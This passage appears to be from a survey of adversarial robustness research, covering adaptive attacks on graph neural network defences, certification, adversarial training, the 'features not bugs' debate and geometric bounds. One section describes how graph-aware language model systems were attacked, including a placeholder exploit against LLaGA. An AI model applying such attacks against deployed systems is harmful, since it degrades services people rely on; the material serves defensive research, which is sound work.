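The team gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and adapted the existing attacks to each defence:

| Defence | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Skip links that the filter would delete |
| SVD-GCN | Favour links that survive the filter |
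| Pro-GNN | Attack several models trained from different random starts, without the penalty on the number of patterns |
| GNNGuard | Let gradients pass the similarity threshold, and enlarge a tiny constant that made them unstable |
| RGCN | Use its gradients directly |
| GRAND | Use the same random choices in every step of the attack |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Compute distances to all nodes, so that every possible new link has a gradient |

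A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. The gradient through a singular value decomposition is very unstable, so the team replaced it. If $D$ holds the attacker's changes and $\mathrm{LR}$ is the low-rank filter, they used

$$\mathrm{LR}(A + D) \approx \mathrm{LR}(A) + D \odot S,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and $S_{ij}$ estimates how much of a change to the link between $i$ and $j$ the filter lets through. The attack can then avoid wasting its budget on links that the filter would erase. It did particularly well by adding links to nodes that already had many. With only 2% of the links in Cora-ML changed, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell below 24%.

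The team tested all seven defences on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, with attacks made before and after training, on single nodes and on the whole test set. For attacks on the whole test set, they summarised robustness by the area between the accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network that uses only the node features. If a defence is less accurate than that network, a user would do better to ignore the graph. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

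These scores were on average 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. An undefended GCN has some robustness too, which accounts for most of the remaining 60%. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their inventors had reported. The comparison seems fair, since Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

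Deleting links worked unusually well against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. This makes sense for GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC, because a deletion leaves no unusual neighbour for their filters to detect. No single attack was best against every defence, but some worked well against defences they weren't designed for, so the team published its altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. Failing the test shows that a defence isn't robust, but passing is only weak evidence that it is. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs made to attack it.

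### A 2026 defence and its tests

Some new defences have still undergone only the older kind of test. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits each node's description into several parts and compares neighbours separately on each part. The network ignores neighbours whose similarity is far from what is typical for that neighbourhood. It also encloses each class in a sphere and can refuse to label a node that lies outside all the spheres.

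The GJDNet paper tested its defence against Nettack, random changes and Min-Max, the version of the PGD link attack made for models that retrain. It reports no attack designed against GJDNet. The undefended GCN's results suggest that the Min-Max test was weak. With 5% of the links in Cora changed, the GCN lost only 0.7 points of accuracy, whereas Metattack had lowered a GCN's accuracy by about 8 points on Cora-ML with the same share of links changed. At 25%, GJDNet was 3.8 points more accurate than the GCN, but it was already 2.4 points more accurate without any attack.

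Cui and colleagues also found that the filter worked best on Cora when it was turned off for nodes with fewer than seven neighbours. Papers in Cora have about four links on average, so the filter doesn't protect many of the nodes whose predicted labels are easiest to change. On PubMed, the older method SimPGCN did better than GJDNet once the attack changed at least 10% of the links. GJDNet may still be robust, but an adaptive attack would be needed to find out.

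### When the correct answer changes

A network that ignores the links would pass all of these tests, because changing the links could not affect its answers. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) argue that such stability can be a mistake. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's neighbours, the paper's most likely subject may change.

To measure this, they needed graphs where the most likely class is known. They generated them with a contextual stochastic block model:

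1. Give each of 1,000 nodes one of two classes by tossing a coin.
2. Draw its features from a normal distribution centred on one point for the first class and on another for the second.
3. Link each pair with a probability of 0.63% if the classes match and 0.15% if they don't.

Because these probabilities are known, one can compute the most likely class of any node exactly, before and after an attack. A node is 4.2 times as likely to link to a given member of a class if it belongs to that class, so each such link multiplies the odds that it belongs by 4.2. Three links to one class give odds of about 74 to 1. Three added links to the other class bring the odds back to even, and a fourth makes the other class more likely unless the features outweigh it.

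The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed after the attacker added links to the other class.

| Links added | Features alone 68% accurate | Features alone 93% accurate | Features alone 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Original number of links + 2 | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

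The last row shows Nettack's usual budget. When the features are weak, an attacker with this budget can change the best answer for almost every node, and a classifier that changes its label to match has made no error.

Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust if it keeps its old label after the most likely class has changed. They measure over-robustness as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond this point. With weak features and as many changes as the node had links, the share for a GCN was 30.3% under a mild attack and 11.4% under Nettack. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, cut the share under the mild attack to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. Ordinary GNNs use the known labels only in training, not when classifying a new node.

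The same networks also had real adversarial examples, often at nearby nodes or when fewer changes were allowed. On Cora-ML, the mild attack needed more than ten changes to flip the predicted class of a typical paper that had only one link, although better-chosen attacks flip such papers easily. The team suspects over-robustness here too, but cannot confirm it because nobody can compute the most likely class of a real paper.

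Many earlier results therefore need to be read differently. When an attack with a large budget has a high success rate, some of the answers counted as errors were probably right, and a defence that withstands such an attack may have stopped using the links. In the synthetic graphs, counting only changes that preserve the class did not affect the ranking of models under strong attacks, but it could change the ranking a lot under the weak attacks that most defence papers used.

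Tampering with a database does not change a paper's subject, and botnet traffic clearly remains malicious whatever else the machine sends. Even in the synthetic graphs, the coin toss fixes each node's class before any links exist, so the attack changes only which class the evidence favours. But a classifier that sees only the altered graph can't distinguish it from an honest graph that looks the same. If it keeps the old label, it will make errors on honest graphs, unless the defender knows something more, such as when each link appeared.

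### Adversarial training without a leak

Mujkanovic's team left out adversarial training because its benefits on graphs were still unclear. Xu and colleagues had reported gains from it in 2019, but Gosch, Geisler and colleagues found in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that most of these gains came from leakage in the evaluation.

In citation graphs, the unlabelled papers used as test nodes are normally part of the graph during training. If the attack comes only after training, a defence could therefore achieve perfect robustness by storing the original graph and restoring it whenever an attacker changes a link, without having learned anything about resisting attacks.

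The early method leaked the same information less obviously. It first trained a GCN on the original graph and used its predictions as labels for the test nodes, then adversarially trained a second network on these labels. When the team separated the two steps, the predicted labels accounted for most of the gain, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the GCN less robust. A more flexible network trained this way kept almost the same accuracy no matter how many links the attacker changed, because it had memorised which labels went with which features.

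The team therefore removed the test nodes from the graph during training. They also replaced the GCN with GPRGNN, which first computes scores $H$ from each node's own features and then mixes them along the links:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\right).$$

The coefficient $\gamma_0$ weights the node itself, $\gamma_1$ weights its immediate neighbourhood, and so on. The network learns these coefficients in training, so it can adjust how much it relies on the links, whereas a GCN uses a fixed mixture.

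The next table shows accuracy on CiteSeer under attacks computed directly on each model. The budget is 25% of the test nodes' links. In the middle column, the attacker also cannot change more than half of any one node's links. Adversarial training used this limited attack.

| Model | No attack | 25%, limit per node | 25%, no limit per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
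| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training and the flexible network each helped somewhat, and together they helped much more, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, the 70.1% overstates robustness. The limit rounds down, so the attacker can't change the links of a node that has only one, and many nodes in citation graphs have one or two. The 60.9% understates robustness, because without a limit the attacker can replace all of a node's neighbours and change its most likely class.

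The attack used in training also affects what the network learns. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore the links almost entirely when the training attack had no limit per node, but continued to use them when the limit was applied. An overly strong training attack can thus produce the over-robustness described above.

Other researchers train against changes to features or to the network's internal values. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, add perturbations to the node descriptions at every layer, reasoning that changes to links, features and weights all affect these descriptions. Mafi and colleagues train against their own closed-form feature attack and report that this recovers a substantial part of the accuracy lost to the attack on Cora and CiteSeer. PGD did more damage than the closed-form attack on both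 graphs, so recovery from the weaker attack is only initial evidence that the defence works.

### Certificates for links

A certificate for a graph proves that no permitted set of link changes can alter a node's label. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses a constraint solver to determine exactly whether an attacker who may change features and a given list of links can alter the label. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) addresses the same question for an attacker who may change only links.

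Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, works for any network, but the noise needs adapting for graphs. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, point out that flipping every entry of Cora-ML's adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random links, compared with an average of 6 real ones. A lower rate would preserve the graph but certify almost nothing, so they use a high rate for deleting existing links and a low one for adding new ones.

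Suppose the noise deletes each existing link with a probability of 60% and adds each missing one with a probability of 1%. An attacker deletes one link. That link is present in 40% of the noisy copies of the original graph, but in only 1% of the copies of the altered graph. If the winning label has 90% of the original vote, the worst case is that it wins every copy that contains the link. The other 50 points then come from copies without the link, which grow from 60% of all copies to 99%. The label keeps at least

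$$0.01 + \frac{0.9 - 0.4}{0.6} \times 0.99 = 0.835$$

of the vote, so the deletion can't change the outcome. The same calculation for five deletions requires about 96% of the original vote, and for three additions about 99%. Additions are harder to certify because the noise rarely adds any particular link. Only the altered links enter the calculation, so its cost doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

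Gosch and colleagues used these two rates to certify their models on CiteSeer:

| Model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified for 3 additions | Certified for 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

The results in the last row are less impressive than they look. Adding 1% of the missing links gives every CiteSeer paper more than 20 random neighbours, and the two rates were meant to prevent this many false links. A network that still classifies 72% of papers correctly is probably relying mostly on their words, and a network that used only the words would have all its correct answers certified for any number of link changes.

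The same baseline is also a problem for certificates against poisoning. The standard method for images divides the training data into many parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A changed example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers choose one label and 30 another, the attacker must change at least 20 votes to force a tie. With 1,000 parts, this method certifies half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels.

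Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show why this fails on graphs. When they divided Cora-ML's links among more than 50 parts, almost no connected neighbourhoods were left, and the classifiers did no better than networks that ignore links. Dividing the labels among 80 parts cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. They address this by filling in each part with predicted labels and links before training on it. The predictions for each part use only that part's own data and data an attacker can't change, so one poisoned link still affects only one vote. They report better certificates for both kinds of poisoning, with good clean accuracy.

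### Language models that read graphs

Some newer systems classify nodes with a large language model instead of a graph network. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, LLaGA and GraphPrompter, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Both leave the language model unchanged and train only a small network that converts the graph into input for the language model. LLaGA lists a node's neighbours in a fixed-length sequence. GraphPrompter summarises the graph with a GNN and adds the node's own text.

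The team applied Nettack and Metattack without adapting either to these systems, and allowed each attack to change up to 10% of the links. The table shows accuracy under Metattack.

| System and graph | No attack | Links changed before training | Links changed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 89% | 79% | 44% |
| LLaGA, CiteSeer | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 90% | 89% | 73% |
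| GraphPrompter, CiteSeer | 70% | 65% | 56% |
| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 90% | 85% | 77% |

This reverses the pattern in GCNs, where Metattack did nearly all its damage by corrupting training. When the attack changed links after training, GraphPrompter lost less than LLaGA on both CiteSeer and PubMed, perhaps because the attack leaves the node's own text intact. When the attack changed links before training, GraphPrompter lost less on CiteSeer but more on PubMed.

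Another weakness, specific to LLaGA, comes from the placeholders it inserts when a node has too few neighbours to fill its sequence. An attacker can link the node to distant, well-connected nodes, which then take the placeholders' positions. Doing this after training reduced accuracy on Cora from 89% to 30%.

Both systems use 7-billion-parameter language models from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models. Olatunji and colleagues propose a defence called GALGuard, in which a language model corrects altered text and defences adapted from graph networks handle the links. The graph defences need testing against adaptive attacks in this setting too, because such attacks removed most of their apparent benefit on graph networks.

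## The relabelled-dataset experiment: do perturbations carry real features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples may arise because the network has learned something true about the data, whereas the linear and boundary-tilting explanations both treat them as a fault in the network. In their view, photographs contain patterns that predict the label on new images but that people can't see or make sense of. Small changes to an image can reverse these patterns. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network uses these patterns as readily as ears or a tail.

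### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions are for two classes, with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \, f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change to each image:

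$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is below zero.

The earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones contains both kinds. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who moves every value by 0.06 only lowers this to 0.84. The average of the weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, is slightly more useful, at 0.95, but the same attack lowers its usefulness to −0.95.

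But the definition is too loose. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a comment on the paper in *Distill*, Goh (2019) combined a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The combination meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although everything predictive in it is robust. The case for non-robust features therefore depends on the experiments.

### Training on labels that look wrong

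The main experiment on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to find a perturbation within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 that makes the network predict this class.
3. Relabel the perturbed image as the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

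The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A clear picture of a cat, for example, might be labelled "deer". If the perturbation were only a quirk of the first network, the second network could not learn to recognise real deer from it.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. Random relabelling picks a class at random for each image. Systematic relabelling moves each image to the next class in the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs, grouped into nine broad classes, with a perturbation budget of 3. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

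| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, systematic relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. A network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% if the test set has equal numbers of each original class.

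Systematic relabelling is the stricter test because visible features can't help the new network classify ordinary images. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random relabelling, half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature would average zero without the attack. The attack raises the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network could learn from this small difference that cats have positive values, so a robust feature could help it classify ordinary images. With systematic relabelling, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the feature averages −0.9. A network that learned from it would misclassify ordinary images.

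In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after random relabelling and 6.81% after systematic relabelling. A deep network might extract more from the robust features, so these features could explain a good part of the 63.3%, but there is no sign that they contributed to the 43.7%.

Another check is to score the new network against the shifted labels, so that calling a cat a "deer" counts as correct. The network trained after systematic relabelling scored only 16.2% on this test, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the clearly visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Small perturbations rarely change a robust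 network's prediction, so the new network could learn little from them.

### A dataset with the fragile patterns removed

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the values $g(x)$ in its last layer before the output for each training image $x$. They then started from an unrelated training image and changed it by gradient descent until its values matched:

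$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The result $x_r$ keeps the label of $x$. It should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the starting image is unrelated to the label. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary network gives a "non-robust" dataset for comparison. The next table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with $L_2$ attacks.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
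|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data gave a network trained in the standard way some robustness, so the training method can't be the only cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples. But the network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

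The gap is wider for $L_\infty$ attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at $8/255$, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the "robust" dataset still contains non-robust features, which would explain at least part of this gap.

### An explanation of transfer

If the fragile patterns are in the data, two networks trained on different images of the same classes should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network should also affect the other. This fits the 2013 finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

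Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the systematically relabelled images. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often the first network's adversarial examples fooled it. This correlation covers only five architectures, but it is what the explanation predicts.

They also worked out a model with two normally distributed classes. As in boundary tilting, low-variance directions make the classifier fragile, but here those directions do predict the class. Suppose one feature has a mean equal to the label and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 times the label and a variance of 0.0025. The second is the better predictor, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. An $L_2$ perturbation of about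 0.12 is enough to reverse the predicted label of an average image.

Adversarial training replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ in this model with

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ shrinks as the training budget grows. If $\lambda$ is 10, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights fall to 0.84 and 0.85. Reversing the label now takes a perturbation of about 0.77. The classifier has become more robust by relying less on its best predictor.

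### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

The title of the 2019 paper suggests that every adversarial example works through real features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that don't. The attack uses the target network $f$ and ten other networks $f_i$ of the same design, trained from different random starting points. It looks for an image $x'$ that the target assigns to the wrong class $t$ but the other networks still label correctly, by minimising

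$$L_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} L_{f_i}(x', y).$$

At $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the resulting examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time but gave a newly trained network the intended label only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the systematic relabelling with both kinds of example:

| Perturbations | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
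|---|---|---|
| PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on the non-transferring examples learned nothing useful from the perturbations. In the PGD row, the new network still learned something from the perturbations but, unlike in the original experiment, it learned more from the visible objects. Whether a network relies more on the fragile patterns therefore depends on the details of the attack.

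Adversarial examples can also arise when the data have no fragile patterns. Nakkiran made all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel in this task. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 reversed its prediction on almost every test image.

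In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs, only to claim that fixing them would not be enough, because a network with no bugs could still rely on fragile patterns. They added that Nakkiran's examples neither transferred between networks nor were useful for training, as their explanation of transfer predicts. Their reply seems right, but it defends a narrower claim than the original paper's title makes.

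The other comments mostly concerned how general the effect is. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary test images from a training set of unaltered images whose labels are all wrong, each taken from another model's errors. The original team replied that such errors also contain information about features. If a model labels a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a second model can learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake.

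Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw non-robust features as one case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations that fail when the data change. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each replicated the relabelling result with their own code.

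The experiment also implies a poisoning attack, as Nakkiran noted. Suppose an attacker perturbs every dog in the training set towards "frog", does the same for the other classes, and leaves all the labels correct. The network then learns to associate the fragile patterns of frogs with the label "dog", and will classify many real frogs as dogs. Renaming the classes turns this into the original experiment, so the attack should produce the shifted label about 43.7% of the time.

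### Are the features useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter standard in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that a real feature should be useful for several kinds of training. They used three methods to train networks without labels on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. They then tested how well a simple classifier could predict the labels from what each network had learned.

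Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. The lowest ratio for any method, including ordinary training with labels, was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even networks with the same architecture, but transferred well between different architectures trained with labels.

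The transfer result limits the 2019 explanation, since the patterns that networks share evidently depend on how they train. The comparison of datasets is less convincing. An image in the non-robust dataset looks like its starting image, which is unrelated to its label, so a network that trains without labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern over the visible object. Even if a pattern helps only networks trained with labels, an attacker can still use it to fool them.

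*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether non-robust features are meaningless. It suggests that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how much an attack relies on features of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after the perturbation. If the output barely changes, the example exploits a bug in the attacked network. If it changes as much as it does between ordinary images of the two classes, the perturbation has altered features that all the copies use.

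Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of the successful adversarial examples were bugs when the perturbation budget was small, but most worked through shared features when it was larger. Adversarial training protected well against bugs, and the attack needed a budget of about $32/255$ to substantially change the features that the robust network used.

The two kinds of adversarial example also react differently to ordinary image changes. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to adversarial examples made with a budget of $16/255$. The network kept the wrong label on standard PGD examples 95.1% of the time, but went back to the correct label on examples made with Nakkiran's method 85.7% of the time.

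These results make a mixture of bugs and features the most plausible explanation of adversarial examples. But the measure assumes that whatever the copies share comes from the data, when they might also share faults in their common design. Superposition is a rival explanation, in which networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have units.

### Brief glimpses

If perturbations contain real information about another class, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The 38 participants saw each photograph for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

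The team computed the perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once. Half of the networks were trained with an added layer that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of the 255 steps, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see the change, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original object.

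Any visible disturbance might cause more mistakes, so the experiment had two controls. In the first, the team turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but removes almost all of its effect on networks. People made more errors with the correctly oriented version. In the second, the photograph showed neither of the two options. For example, viewers might have to answer "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" at a budget of 40. People chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance.

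*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an effect size for an experiment with the same design and number of people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down one, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. Some of this increase may be because the perturbation covered important details. In a version with unlimited time, people still misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% in the control.

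### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants and a different comparison:

- One copy had a perturbation that made networks more confident in the photograph's own class, and the other had one that made them less confident.
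- One copy had a perturbation towards another class, and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation.
- The two copies had perturbations towards two different wrong classes.

The third comparison is the most convincing. Participants might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they had to pick the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices differed between the two tasks in the direction the networks predicted. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not produce this result.

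Participants chose the predicted copy more often than chance, by 3 to 5 points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two, averaged over all budgets. The bias grew with the budget but was detectable even at 2 steps, half the usual ImageNet budget.

At that budget, participants in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in computing the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the effect was 2 percentage points for humans and about 35 for the network, roughly 18 times as large. The comparison also overstates how strongly the perturbations affect people, because participants only had to say which of two nearly identical pictures was more cat-like. When they had to classify a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

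Other experiments used stranger or more heavily altered images and reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can often predict the label a machine will give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak and fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Superficial cues such as colour could explain much of the remaining agreement. The paired photographs are better evidence because both copies show the same object and differ only in the perturbation.

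The two studies of photographs used only perturbations computed against several networks at once. Such attacks tend to produce patterns that many networks share, while Nakkiran's attack is designed to avoid those patterns. The human results therefore support the idea that some perturbations contain real information about the target class, but they don't show that people would respond to an example computed against a single network.

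## Explanations from high-dimensional geometry and from shared internal directions

Some theorems show that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of the input space, whatever the classifier. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point can be close to a set that fills only a small part of the space. If a classifier misclassifies the points in that set, most of the inputs it classifies correctly are close to one it gets wrong.

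### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a very simple task, in which a classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered on the origin. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. PGD still found errors, even when each altered point had to stay on its own sphere so that its true label could not change. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

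On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 for 500 dimensions. Nearly all of the surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. The errors are furthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions the cap has to reach down to a height of 0.10 to cover 1% of the surface, so a point on the equator is only 0.10 away. If the classifier gets a share $\mu$ wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

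$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from randomised smoothing. For one error in 10 million this is 0.23, so the network's 0.18 was not far from the best possible.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one exists for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with squared units, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. After training on 50 million points, the ellipsoid lay entirely between the two spheres. After only 1 million points, the ellipsoid cut through the spheres along most of its axes, though the network still made no errors on 20 million random test points.

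They also checked whether the average distance to the nearest error depends on the error rate in the same way on MNIST. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error had an average distance of 1.3. They then constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away on average. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a far more robust classifier with about the same error rate.

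### A bound for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version that doesn't depend on the error rate. The argument has three steps:

1. A classifier divides the input space into one region per class. Pick a class whose region fills at most half the space. Everything outside that region then fills at least half.
2. In many dimensions, the points within a short distance $\epsilon$ of a set that fills half the space make up almost all of the space.
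3. Only a tiny part of the chosen region is therefore further than $\epsilon$ from another label. Unless the real members of the class crowd into that part, the classifier either mislabels most of them or has an adversarial example close to them.

For images with values between 0 and 1 and an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the share of the class that is misclassified or vulnerable is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

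$U$ is the highest density of the class relative to that of a class spread evenly over all possible images. For an evenly spread class, $U$ is 1, and a budget of 1 gives 99.97%. This budget allows only a small change, since two random noise images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart.

Shafahi and colleagues give a similar bound of $1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n}$ for an attacker who may change only $k$ of the $n$ values, but by any amount. With $U = 1$, changing 153 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is enough for 99.9% of the class.

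Daniely notes that Shamir and colleagues have also studied attacks that change few input values. A few may be enough because, in a region where a ten-class network is linear, changing ten input values generally gives an attacker enough freedom to set all ten class scores. But the required changes might be too large for a valid image, or might move the image into a region where the network follows a different linear function.

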